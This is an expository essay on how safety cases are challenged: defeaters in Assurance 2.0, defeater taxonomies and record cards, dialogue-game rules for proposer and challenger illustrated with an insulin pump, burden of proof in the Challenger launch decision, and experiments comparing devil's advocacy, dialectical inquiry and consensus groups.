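Assurance 2.0, the method that the reviewers of DeepMind's case used, is closer to GSN in this respect, but treats open doubts more strictly. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) describe their software for the method in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*. A defeater appears as a red oval that can point at any part of the argument. It may start out as vague as "I think there is something wrong here", but somebody must later either dismiss it or turn it into a specific objection with its own supporting argument. Until then, the software labels the affected claim "unsupported", and the label spreads upward to the top claim, so a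 single open doubt leaves the whole case incomplete.

Even when an investigation confirms a defeater, the software normally labels the claim unsupported rather than false. This is logically sound, because showing that 400 tests are too few does not show that the pump overdoses people.

Bloomfield and colleagues also require a proposer to answer an objection by attacking the challenger's reasons for it. If the challenger objects that the pump may exceed maxDose and the proposer replies only that this is not true, the proposer has repeated the original claim as a double negation.

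Bloomfield and colleagues' software assumes by default that every step of the argument is sound until somebody attaches a defeater to it. This is questionable because a step that nobody has read looks the same as one that has survived a month of attack. They considered tick boxes for approved steps, which would at least have recorded that somebody had looked, but preferred defeaters because a defeater records *why* a step is unsound.

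An author who prefers eliminative argumentation can use it in the same software by attaching the claim "the system is unsafe" to the top claim, breaking it down into ways the system could be unsafe, and refuting each. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, prefer to establish directly that a system is safe, but they admit that nobody can know that a list of hazards is complete. An ordinary safety case can therefore also show only that there are no known circumstances in which the system is unsafe. The choice of style affects what the author looks for more than what the argument can prove.

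### Where doubts come from

Some doubts apply to every argument of a given type. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton catalogued about 30 common types, each with a set of critical questions. There are six for an appeal to expert opinion. If the pump's safety case relies on a doctor who approved maxDose, the challenger can ask how credible the doctor is as a source, whether other experts agree, and what evidence the opinion rests on. A question without a good answer becomes a defeater. Yuan and Kelly brought the technique to safety engineering, and their questions about the pump's tests are critical questions of this sort. Their work is an exception. Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of safety cases in more than 1,000 articles in the journal *Argumentation*.

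Challengers can also work from lists of past mistakes. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters from 20 years of literature into seven categories, including logical fallacies, changes in operating conditions and weak evidence. Its examples come from small drones. In one, an engineer generalises too hastily, measuring battery use on two one-minute flights and concluding that the battery will last for eight minutes. In another, an engineer treats a wind forecast as more precise than it is, approving a flight because the forecast gusts are 17.9 metres per second and the limit is 18.

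The taxonomy is a useful prompt, but the search behind it found only six safety arguments with published defeaters, some of them the team's own. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that a list built this way may reinforce familiar patterns and overlook new risks.

A label can also mislead a critic. The taxonomy gives "The sUAS is safe because it has flown successfully in the last 100 flights" as an example of the gambler's fallacy (an sUAS is a small drone). But 100 successful flights are evidence, and under the same assumptions as for the pump, they rule out a failure rate above about 3%. A bound of 3% is far too high, and a critic who dismisses the flights as a fallacy will not think to ask for more of them.

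Bringing in new people can raise other doubts. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) presented parts of their safety case templates for autonomous systems at two "defeater workshops" attended by British defence officials and outside experts from the United States and Germany. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case to discover doubts. Language models can draft defeaters too, but in a test by Viger, Murphy and colleagues, developers confirmed only 25% of 171 such drafts as reasonable doubts or errors.

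Somebody has to record each doubt well enough for others to judge it. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for good records, and designed a one-page form around the questions what, why, who, when, where and how. The form records who raised the doubt and what expertise they had, which assumptions the doubt depends on, how severe it is, how the team responded and what risk remains. It also records the doubt's status, such as open, mitigated or residual.

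One sample card concerns a drone that must detect other aircraft. One assumption in the safety case was that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable. According to the card, combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their errors, and the proposed fix is not available on every type of drone. The card's status is still open. This much detail would not fit into a box on a diagram, and Gohar and colleagues warn that diagrams quickly become unwieldy when people try to include it, even with GSN's newer extensions.

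They also found that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work". A form that asks how and under what conditions the system would fail should discourage these. But they have illustrated the cards with only two case studies and not yet tested them with users. A team with hundreds of doubts also may not have time to fill in a page for each.

### How a doubt ends

A challenger might object that a rare software fault could make the pump exceed maxDose. The manufacturer can try to refute this with a mathematical proof that the software never commands a dose above maxDose. The challenger may then ask whether the proof covers the software as installed. If it does, the doubt is closed without changing the pump.

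If the proof fails, the manufacturer can change the system, for example by adding a separate device that cuts off the flow at maxDose whatever the software commands. Bloomfield and colleagues mention monitors of this kind as one possible response to a confirmed defeater. The argument would then depend on the cut-off device, which the challenger can question next.

The manufacturer could also weaken the claim. If the 400 tests represent real use, they support the claim that the pump exceeds maxDose on fewer than 0.75% of doses. This weaker claim is useful to a regulator because it makes clear that nobody should approve such a pump. But weakening a claim deep in the diagram is safe only if somebody then checks whether the top claim still follows from it.

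Finally, the manufacturer can accept the doubt. The software and the cut-off device might both fail at the same moment, and no affordable design can exclude every combination of faults. A defeater that nobody has refuted but that the responsible people knowingly accept is a residual doubt. Goodenough and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any doubt that is still open. The difference matters because a doubt that nobody has yet investigated should not be mistaken for one that somebody has weighed and accepted.

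Bloomfield and Rushby recommend keeping closed doubts in the file so that later reviewers with the same worry can see how the developers dealt with it. Because a full refutation can be tedious, they also allow a developer who is satisfied that a defeater is wrong to mark it "addressed" by hand, with an explanation. This is sensible in a large case, but it means that the support for an "addressed" mark can range from a proof to a paragraph of explanation.

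Residual doubts get more generous treatment, as the software counts them as false when it works out whether the top claim holds. Bloomfield and Rushby point out the oddity themselves: they gain confidence that a system has no faults by ignoring the doubts that might reveal some. Their defence is that somebody has judged the risk from each doubt, its likelihood multiplied by its cost, to be insignificant. To check whether the doubts are still insignificant when taken together, they derive an upper bound on the probability that the claim C is false:

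P(C is false) ≤ P(gap in the reasoning) + P(bad evidence) + P(misapplied step)

A gap in the reasoning might be an overlooked ninth hazard, bad evidence might be readings from a faulty flow meter, and a misapplied step might be a proof about a different model of pump. The bound is cautious because it assumes that the claim is false if any of these doubts is right. If a manufacturer accepts 40 residual doubts and gives each a probability of 0.1%, they add up to a bound of 4%, which is high for a pump that can kill its wearer. The bound covers only the doubts that somebody has identified, and estimating how many everybody missed is a separate problem.

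A team with dozens of open doubts has to decide which to investigate first. For frontier AI, Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose ranking each defeater by its effect on the logic of the argument, its effect on the probability of the top claim, how likely investigation is to confirm it, and how much effort it will take to resolve. For the pump, the doubt about who chose maxDose and for what body weight should rank near the top because it could invalidate the case, it may well be justified, and a phone call might settle it.

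Effort is the most dangerous of these factors. If a team always starts with the doubts that take little effort to resolve, the ones that take a lot will still be open shortly before the planned release, when the pressure to accept them is greatest.

### Can anyone know that no doubts remain?

Bloomfield and Rushby want developers and reviewers to stop only when the case is indefeasible. They call a case indefeasible when people have considered and countered all reasonable doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. Residual doubts are allowed because the decision-maker already knows about them. This is a better target than n|n because it takes into account whether a doubt matters. A single open doubt about maxDose would make the case defeasible, but a hundred about the colour of the pump's casing would not.

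But nobody could meet the standard if it were taken literally. Bloomfield and Rushby write that indefeasibility is lost when there *may* be doubts that we do not know about, and such doubts may always exist. The engineers who designed the A320's brakes could have sincerely believed, before the Warsaw accident, that they had answered every important question about them. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's Gemini case raised ten defeaters that the company had not noted, and a second group might raise more.

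The standard is more reasonably read as requiring confidence, not certainty. People can achieve confidence, but some do so too easily, and one team may be confident after an afternoon when another needs a year. The claim that no important doubts remain therefore needs its own evidence, such as who searched, for how long, and whether they were still finding serious doubts when they stopped. Bloomfield and colleagues leave the systematic search for defeaters to a separate document, so their 2024 report explains how to record doubts but not how to tell whether a search was good enough.

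Some of this evidence is easy to collect. In *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, Millet, Diemert and colleagues tracked how quickly their team added defeaters to a safety case, and used the rate to judge when the team understood the system well enough to question its designers. A falling rate might also suggest that a search is nearly finished, but it might equally mean that the searchers are tired or all think alike.

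A regulator can also make the standard easier to meet by approving only limited use at first. Bloomfield and Rushby note that when a new type of aircraft enters service, the authorities need confidence only in the first six months of flying by a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, the experience supports confidence in the next six months with more aircraft. Similarly, a regulator could approve a few hundred pumps for half a year and require the manufacturer to report every dose. The regulator would still not know whether it had heard every important doubt, but any problems it missed would harm fewer people and be discovered sooner.

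### Results from industry

Most published experience with eliminative argumentation comes from Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian company that assesses safety-critical software and develops a software tool for the method. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2020 paper by two of the company's engineers, Diemert and Joyce, who used the method on seven industrial systems. Four were automotive, two were for railways and one was an industrial controller. The arguments ranged from 14 to 513 nodes (boxes in the diagram). Diemert and Joyce report that the method increased confidence and helped independent assessors. They presented these lessons informally and did not publish the full arguments, so outsiders cannot check whether the systems deserved the extra confidence.

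The company's best-documented project concerns the Large Hadron Collider, the 27-kilometre particle accelerator at CERN. Its protection system detects particles that stray from their path and must extract the beams within 400 microseconds, before they damage the machine. Three of the company's engineers and a doctoral student built a safety case for it from public documents. The safety case took 91.9 working days to build and has 506 nodes, 105 of which are defeaters.

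One claim is that the system will pass on an order to dump the beams in less than 100 microseconds. A defeater attached to this claim is that the line carrying the order may be damaged. The team answered it by pointing to the design, in which the line carries a continuous signal that means "carry on". If the line breaks, the signal stops, and this triggers a dump.

Three senior CERN experts then reviewed the argument and agreed that 104 of the 105 defeaters were relevant. The experts or the documents could explain how the design dealt with most of these, as one would expect of a machine that had been running for years. The public documents did not resolve the remaining ten. Millet and colleagues, who described the project first, write that these ten "expose unmitigated risks". Viger and colleagues conclude only that the public documents did not detail them. This more cautious conclusion is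 better supported, because the machine may deal with risks in ways the public documents don't describe. Neither paper reports that CERN changed anything as a result.

Viger and colleagues calculate that the team found 94% of the relevant defeaters, 102 out of 108. Of the other six, the team had dismissed two as irrelevant and written three as claims, so only one was entirely new. But the 108 include only what the team listed and what the CERN experts noticed while reading the finished argument. Nobody searched the system independently, so the figure doesn't show how many defeaters both groups missed. The three experts also co-wrote the paper.

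A smaller but more persuasive finding came from joint reviews by the team, whose members had each worked on one part of the protection system. They found six places where one part of the argument relied on another, all underneath defeaters. For example, one engineer had claimed that the absorbers could safely take a stray beam. The evidence covered beams of normal density, and the defeater was that the beam might be abnormal. The answer was in a colleague's section, on the monitors that keep the density normal. An engineer who only had to support the claim about the absorbers could have stopped at their heat capacity. The study had no cooperative team working from the same documents, so it cannot show whether ordinary reviewers would have made the same connection.

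## Rules for a dialogue between proposer and challenger

Suppose a challenger asks why the insulin pump will never exceed maxDose, and the manufacturer answers that it never will. This obviously does not answer the question, but drawing the exchange on a diagram does not oblige the manufacturer to give a better answer.

A dialogue game is a set of rules for an argument between two parties. The rules specify which moves the parties may make, which moves may answer which, how each move changes the record of what a party stands by, and when the argument ends. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) traces such systems back to medieval logic, and the modern study of them to the philosopher Charles Hamblin, who published his first such system in 1970. Hamblin defined such a system as "no more nor less than a regulated dialogue or family of dialogues" (quoted in *Wittgenstein’s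 Influence On Hamblin’s Concept Of ‘Dialectical’*, 2010).

### Moves and commitment stores

Most games in which one party tries to persuade the other use some version of these six moves, which Prakken lists with their usual replies:

| Move | Effect on the speaker's commitment store | Usual replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim a statement | Adds the statement | Ask why, concede it, or claim the opposite |
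| Ask why | None | Give reasons, or withdraw the statement |
| Give reasons | Adds the reasons | Ask why about a reason, or concede it; some games also allow a counterargument |
| Concede a statement | Adds the statement | None |
| Withdraw a statement | Removes the statement | None |
| Ask for an opinion | None | Claim the statement, claim the opposite, or decline to commit |

A commitment store is the public record of what a party has asserted or conceded, which may differ from what the party believes. Prakken's example is a defendant who maintains his innocence in court although he knows he is guilty. In a safety review, the challenger can hold the manufacturer to what it has said, whatever its engineers think.

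The most important rule for safety is that a party must support a claim or withdraw it when the other side asks why. Hamblin's own rules also let the party simply assert the claim again, as Walton (2011) notes in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*. Walton and Erik Krabbe closed this gap in a 1995 system, where a party that defends its assertion against a challenge must offer at least one argument in its next move.

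Some philosophers think that a few claims, such as "I have ten fingers", need no defence. In a review, the proposer and challenger can allow for this by agreeing at the start on a list of undisputed facts, which Prakken calls the context. The manufacturer would like maxDose on the list, but the challenger should refuse.

Parties may change their minds, but they have to do it openly. If the challenger concedes that the flow meter was accurate and later claims that its wrong readings concealed an overdose, the manufacturer can demand that the challenger give up one of the two statements. Hamblin made this demand a separate move, called "resolve". Walton and Krabbe add that a withdrawal succeeds only if the statement no longer follows from the rest of the speaker's store. This stops a manufacturer from withdrawing an embarrassing claim while keeping two others that together imply it.

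Dialogue games differ in how they treat silence, which matters when a safety case has hundreds of claims. In a 1979 system by Mackenzie, a claim commits the listener as well as the speaker until the listener challenges it. A challenger who ran out of time would therefore be recorded as accepting every claim they had not challenged. Walton and Krabbe instead require each side to concede or challenge every premise in its next turn, including the unstated premise that connects the reasons to the conclusion. This would take longer, but people could tell afterwards which claims the challenger had considered.

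Prakken's own framework lets the parties postpone replies and tracks who is ahead. A move stands if the other side has conceded it, if nobody has attacked it, or if every attack on it has fallen. It falls as soon as one attack on it stands. The proposer is ahead while the opening claim stands. One version also requires every move to be relevant, meaning that it attacks an earlier move whose fall would put the speaker ahead. This prevents a challenger from pursuing a premise that makes no difference to whether the opening claim stands.

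The challenger wins if the proposer withdraws the opening claim, and the proposer wins if the challenger concedes it. Often neither happens, and under Walton and Krabbe's rules the dialogue then ends after an agreed number of turns without a winner. In a safety review, a draw should count against the proposer because the claim has still not been established, but the people running the review have to say so in advance. They can also let a third party decide, as in a court.

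### Ten moves on the insulin pump

The following exchange uses Prakken's moves and Hamblin's demand to resolve. It involves eight statements:

- **C**: No single dose will exceed maxDose.
- **T**: In 400 tests, no dose exceeded maxDose.
- **S**: If T is true, then so is C.
- **F**: A pump that exceeds maxDose once in 134 doses will still pass all 400 tests about one time in 20.
- **R**: The tests resemble real use.
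- **W**: With 95% confidence, the pump exceeds maxDose on at most 0.75% of doses.
- **M**: The testers tried only mid-range doses.
- **V**: With 95% confidence, the pump exceeds maxDose on at most 0.75% of mid-range doses.

| | Move | Proposer's store | Challenger's store |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Proposer claims C | C | Empty |
| 2 | Challenger asks why C | C | Empty |
| 3 | Proposer gives T as the reason | C, T, S | Empty |
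| 4 | Challenger concedes T, but gives F as a reason to reject S | C, T, S | T, F, not S |
| 5 | Proposer concedes F and withdraws S and C | T, F | T, F, not S |
| 6 | Proposer claims W, giving T and R as reasons | T, F, R, W | T, F, not S |
| 7 | Challenger asks whether the testers tried any large doses | T, F, R, W | T, F, not S |
| 8 | Proposer answers no, and so asserts M | T, F, R, W, M | T, F, not S |
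| 9 | Challenger demands that the proposer resolve the conflict between R and M | T, F, R, W, M | T, F, not S |
| 10 | Proposer withdraws R and W, and claims V, giving T and M as reasons | T, F, M, V | T, F, not S |

The manufacturer weakens its claim twice. It gives up "never" at move 5 and claims a failure rate instead at move 6. At move 10 it limits that rate to the kind of dose the testers tried. If it had had a mathematical proof that the software never commands a dose above maxDose, it could have withdrawn S at move 5 and kept defending C. By Prakken's scoring, the manufacturer is behind after move 2, ahead after move 3 and behind again after move 4.

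Move 7 does the most damage, although it doesn't attack anything. Lawyers also cross-examine by asking questions without revealing their purpose, and Prakken observes that games with strict rules about replies don't handle this well. In his example, a prosecutor asks a witness whether he is a student and whether the day in question fell in the summer holiday, and only then asks whether all students are away in the summer. If the challenger had to announce the purpose of every question, the manufacturer might have answered move 7 more carefully.

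Walton and Krabbe's rules would not allow move 4, because they do not include counterarguments. The challenger could only ask why S, and the manufacturer would have to find the flaw in its own reasoning.

### Who has to prove what

The challenger never asserts that the pump is unsafe, so the manufacturer should not ask the challenger to prove that it is. Hamblin considered a rule that would prevent this, but did not make it compulsory. Under the rule, a party may ask "why?" only about a statement that the other side is committed to and the asker is not. A safety review needs this rule because the manufacturer may be tempted to answer any awkward question with "show me one dose that went over the limit".

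Walton distinguishes two burdens of proof. The parties assign the global burden at the start, and whoever holds it fails if the main question is still open at the end. A local burden falls on whoever makes an assertion. A challenger who asserts F must be ready to show the arithmetic, and one who asserts that the pump doubles doses at midnight must be ready to point to the code. The manufacturer keeps the global burden in both cases.

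In Walton's example, Alfred says that Bob stole Kathy's rake and cites Mary as a witness. Dana replies that Mary has lied in the past. Instead of defending his witness, Alfred asks Dana to prove that Bob did *not* steal the rake. Dana can answer because Bob happens to have a bill of sale. A reviewer of a new machine rarely has comparable evidence when asked to prove that the machine is unsafe.

A badly chosen rule can unintentionally shift the burden of proof. Prakken examines a protocol by Parsons and colleagues that is meant to make parties argue rationally. With some of the attitudes a designer can assign, a party must assert the opposite of a claim whenever it can construct an argument for that opposite, instead of just asking why. Prakken applies this to a dispute in which Paul says his car is safe and Olga doubts it. Olga has to claim that the car is unsafe and defend that claim, and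 Paul never explains why it is safe.

The most famous case of a reversed burden of proof is a teleconference on the evening of January 27, 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger, argued against launching it the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the boosters, and the engineers recommended against flying below 53°F, the O-rings' temperature on the coldest previous flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F.

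Managers at NASA's Marshall center objected, and one said he was appalled. When somebody asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he didn't have the data. Thiokol's managers conferred privately for about half an hour and then reversed the recommendation. The next day a joint failed and all seven astronauts died.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that his company had always had to show it was ready to fly. He said that on the evening before the launch, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that the company was unable to do so.

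In a dialogue game, the same lack of data leads to opposite decisions depending on which claim has to be supported. There are no data below 53°F, so anyone who has to support the claim that the seals will work at 26°F must withdraw it, and the launch waits. If someone has to show instead that the seals will fail, they must withdraw that claim for the same reason, and the launch goes ahead. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that Boisjoly could not have proved that the seals would fail, since five of them held.

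The reversal probably explains only part of the decision. NASA's managers gave technical reasons for flying, and in Thiokol's tests O-rings had still sealed after engineers cut large pieces out of them. The engineers' evidence on temperature was mixed, because soot had got past a seal on a flight launched at 75°F. Jerry Mason, the senior Thiokol manager present, testified that NASA's remarks made little difference to him. The NASA manager who was appalled had also said that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so the engineers would have prevailed if their own managers had backed them.

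### Software for argument review

Yuan and Kelly wanted to bring dialogue games into safety engineering. In 2011 they planned software that would apply the rules, keep the history of a review and the parties' commitments as evidence, and advise users on what to ask next.

With a colleague, they then studied five established dialogue models, found strengths and drawbacks in each, and designed a new one for argument review. It supports information-seeking as well as persuasion, since a reviewer often has to learn how a system works before challenging anything. They built a prototype over several rounds and tried it with users. The users' evaluations suggested that the approach is useful, but reviewers can consider a tool useful even if it doesn't help them find more flaws.

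Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, acknowledge that the quality of a review still depends largely on the reviewers' expertise and sense of strategy. To help reviewers, they propose translating safety arguments into formal logic so that software can look for fallacies. For example, if an argument infers that a system is safe because each of its parts is safe, the software would look for a premise about how the parts interact and report a fallacy if there is none.

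This would catch real omissions. But a proposer could pass the software's check by adding the premise that the parts do not interact, whether or not this is true.

### How a false claim can win

The rules of a dialogue game have the same weakness. They can keep the proposer consistent and both sides on topic, but they cannot ensure that the premises are true. If the challenger had conceded R instead of asking about large doses, the manufacturer would have kept W without anyone breaking a rule. Neither party asked whether maxDose is right for a small child. Prakken separates the rules from the strategy for playing well, and a manufacturer who argues skilfully for a bad pump may well beat a challenger who has found a real fault but argues poorly.

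Some designers have tried to make the rules require honesty. In the strictest version of the protocol that caused Olga trouble, a party may assert only what it can support with an argument that withstands the counterarguments it knows of. When the parties are software agents, a program with access to their beliefs can check this. Nobody can inspect a manufacturer's beliefs, so an engineer who knows about the midnight fault can keep defending the pump.

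Prakken notes that a challenger can avoid losing by asking "why" indefinitely, first about each reason and then about every reason given for it. As remedies, he mentions the agreed list of undisputed facts and a third party who can reverse the burden of proof after a challenge, so that the challenger has to argue against the premise.

The second remedy is risky in a safety review, because a demand that the objector produce evidence defeated Boisjoly. He had given reasons, including the soot he had seen on recovered hardware after the coldest flight, but his critics wanted numbers. A chair could reasonably ask a challenger for *some* reason to doubt the flow meter once the manufacturer has produced its calibration certificate. But reversing the burden of proof is tolerable only if it applies to one premise at a time and the challenger can meet it by giving a reason.

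There is little evidence about how these rules work in industry. Chinneck and Oakshott (2021), in *Six Honest Serving Men for Today (Dialectic Argumentation for Assurance Cases)*, were still trying to raise the profile of dialectic argumentation among safety engineers sixteen years after British defence officials first asked for attempts to refute safety cases. The Safety-Critical Systems Club had a working group dedicated to the approach, but the need to publicise it suggests that engineers did not yet use it routinely.

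## Assigned critics, rival plans and sincere dissenters in group sessions

Since the 1970s, psychologists and management researchers have run experiments testing whether a group decides better when someone has to argue against its plan. Some groups get a critic, while others work on the same problem without one. The studies of DeepMind's safety case and of the Large Hadron Collider had no such comparison group.

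Researchers mostly compare three formats. In devil's advocacy, a critic attacks the proposal regardless of their own beliefs and offers no alternative. In dialectical inquiry, two sides debate the proposal and a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. In a consensus discussion, the group works towards a decision that every member can accept, so this format is the closest to a cooperative review.

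### How the sessions run

The original devil's advocate was a Catholic official. According to *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023), Pope Sixtus V created the post in the late sixteenth century, and its holder had to document every possible argument against a candidate for sainthood.

Modern experimenters often split a small group in half. Suppose four people have read the insulin pump's safety case and must advise on whether to approve it. In devil's advocacy, one pair writes a recommendation to approve the pump and lists the assumptions behind it, for example that the 400 tests resemble real use and that maxDose is right for every wearer. The other pair attacks the recommendation's facts, assumptions and reasoning without proposing an alternative. The first pair revises the recommendation and hands it back, and the exchange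 continues until all four can accept a version.

Dialectical inquiry starts with the same document, but the other pair reverses its main assumptions and works out what would follow. For example, if maxDose is too high for some wearers, the panel might approve the pump only for adults above a certain weight. The two pairs then debate which assumptions the evidence supports and agree on a list of those it does before anyone drafts a joint recommendation. Mitroff and Emshoff, the management researchers who developed the method in the 1970s, also had participants rate each assumption for importance and certainty (Simko, 1992, *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies for Strategic Decision-Making*). The assumption about maxDose would rank high on importance and low on certainty, so the panel should spend much of its time on it.

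A consensus discussion has no opposing sides, and members are usually told to say what they think, not to give in just to avoid conflict, and not to settle disagreements by a vote. Many real meetings are less careful, so consensus groups are not an obviously bad alternative to compare critics with in an experiment.

### Experiments without a debate

The early laboratory tests involved no debate. Simko describes one by Cosier and colleagues in which 108 business students each managed a small shop, setting prices, product mix, advertising and promotions over eight rounds. After the second round, some students received an expert's plan alone. Others received a plan with a written critique, to represent devil's advocacy, or a plan with a counterplan, to represent dialectical inquiry. A control group received no advice. The students with the critique made more profit than those with the counterplan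 or the plan alone in all three simulated markets, and more than the control group in two of the three.

Cosier's team also had 84 MBA students make a series of predictions, with advice that either conflicted or mostly agreed. The students thought the conflicting advice was more helpful, but it did not make their predictions significantly more accurate.

Mitroff objected that such experiments did not test dialectical inquiry. He saw the method as a way for people with a real stake in a problem to discover new options through heated debate, which a student reading two documents cannot do. The objection is fair, but he and his colleagues had weaker evidence. They worked with managers in real organisations, and Simko notes that their field studies did not compare dialectical inquiry with any other method. The studies therefore cannot show that it did better than an ordinary well-run meeting.

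*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies from fifty years and found that the case and field studies support dialectical inquiry, while the experiments favour devil's advocacy. Charles Schwenk, one of the experimenters, had pooled the earlier research in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that individuals who heard from a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who did not.

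That result is encouraging, but much of this research compared the critics with a weak alternative. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making*, describe the earlier experiments as comparing the two techniques with expert advice that nobody contested. A cooperative reviewer who asks for more tests near the dose limit already improves on uncontested advice.

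### Critics against consensus groups

In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus in live groups. The groups analysed a business case, and judges rated their recommendations and assumptions. Groups using either of the first two formats wrote better recommendations than the consensus groups. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches to Strategic Decision Making*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) reported the same result with fast-rising middle managers, so the result does not depend on using students. In all three formats, the managers also made better decisions, and made them faster, as they gained experience.

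One reason may be that critics stop a group from wasting what its members know. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with the average work of its members. Groups using either conflict format did significantly better than that average, but consensus groups did not. So a consensus meeting of four people may have added little to what a typical member could have written alone.

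Online groups did not show the same benefit. Fjermestad's *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (2005) found no difference in decision effectiveness between dialectical inquiry and consensus, though the groups using dialectical inquiry believed they had evaluated the problem in more depth.

The quality of assumptions matters most for a safety case, because an unexamined assumption about maxDose could invalidate the whole argument. In 1986, both conflict formats brought out better assumptions than consensus, and dialectical inquiry did best. The 1989 study with managers found no difference between the two conflict formats. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups work on a complex planning task. Devil's advocacy produced the better assumptions but took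 longer. A panel that wants to expose assumptions therefore has some reason to prefer either format to consensus, but no good reason to prefer one format to the other.

The methods that produced better decisions also tended to reduce goodwill. Members of the 1986 consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more willing to accept their group's decision. The managers in the 1989 study also accepted decisions less readily when they had reached them through conflict. These results should worry a company whose engineers have to carry out the decision, but they should worry a regulator less, because the consensus groups in these experiments made worse decisions even though their members accepted them more readily.

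Some studies, however, have found that participants were more satisfied when their sessions included conflict. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the 1986 design with a computerised business game, using 16 groups of students and eight groups of managers. Participants were more satisfied with both conflict formats than with consensus, and found the structured debate exhilarating. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, also report greater satisfaction among 12 groups when a language model played devil's advocate, but they did not measure whether the decisions improved.

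Chanin and Simko also criticise the 1986 experiment for relying on judges, reasonably, because a judge may prefer a plan that answers objections well whether or not it would work. Their own measure is not obviously better. Groups that used dialectical inquiry spent more on factories and research, which Chanin and Simko take as a sign of long-term thinking, but spending more is not necessarily wiser. They also had only two groups of managers for each format.

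### Playing a part and meaning it

An assigned critic may privately think the system is safe. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, tested whether this matters by keeping the critic's arguments the same and changing only what people believed about the critic.

Nemeth describes the first experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant considered a compensation claim in what seemed to be a group of four, but the experimenters had written the other three members' arguments in advance. Two members agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. The third, person B, either agreed too or argued for a high sum. Some participants believed that this was B's true opinion, while others knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case.

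The participants who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of ways to support the opinion they already held, rather than considering the case from other angles, as Nemeth had hoped dissent would make people do. A mock objection can therefore leave a group with more arguments for its original view. The experiment measured thoughts, not decisions, so it does not show that these people chose badly.

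It also left open what B really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. This time they measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced, and sincere dissent did better than all three. The last result is surprising because that advocate held the opposing view too. Being asked to play the part seems to have been enough to weaken the effect.

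Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. You and a sincere opponent can persuade each other, but a role-player will keep objecting until the exercise ends. Role-players may also not try very hard. According to *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract in Business Standard from a book on group decisions, a devil's advocate gains little by pressing an unpopular argument and often lets the majority refute it.

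After US intelligence agencies failed to foresee the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the director of central intelligence, William Colby, wanted some automatic challenge to the consensus. According to Marchio, Colby's staff interviewed senior officials about appointing devil's advocates. Some replied that the role pushes people into ever more extreme positions, partly because everyone knows they are acting. Another asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a devil's advocate's conclusion when nobody had reason to think it was correct. Marchio found no record that Colby adopted the scheme.

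That official had a point. A panel can weigh an objection the way the reviewers of DeepMind's case weighed test results, by how much more likely it is if the case is flawed than if it is sound. A devil's advocate objects to every safety case, so the ratio is 1 and the mere fact that one has objected is not evidence of a flaw. Suppose an engineer sincerely objects to 60% of the cases that have a fatal flaw and to 15% of those that don't. The ratio is then 4, and a listener who thought there was a 10% chance of a fatal flaw should raise that to about 31%.

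A critic's sincerity shouldn't matter when anyone on the panel can check the objection, such as arithmetic showing that 400 tests are too few. It matters more when the objection rests on judgement, such as a doctor's view that maxDose is too high for a small child. Nemeth's compensation case also rested on judgement, so her results may exaggerate how much role-playing weakens an objection that the panel can check.

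### Combining a role with real disagreement

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey tested real and assigned dissent in the same experiment, reported in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002). They put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups all three members already favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. In half of the experimental conditions, groups also had a devil's advocate. The experimenters then looked at whether each group mainly sought information that supported its favourite option.

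Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to prevent this bias. An important reason is that people become less confident when they learn that a colleague disagrees, which gives them more reason to look at opposing evidence. The study measured which information groups looked for, but a group can still decide badly after looking at the right evidence.

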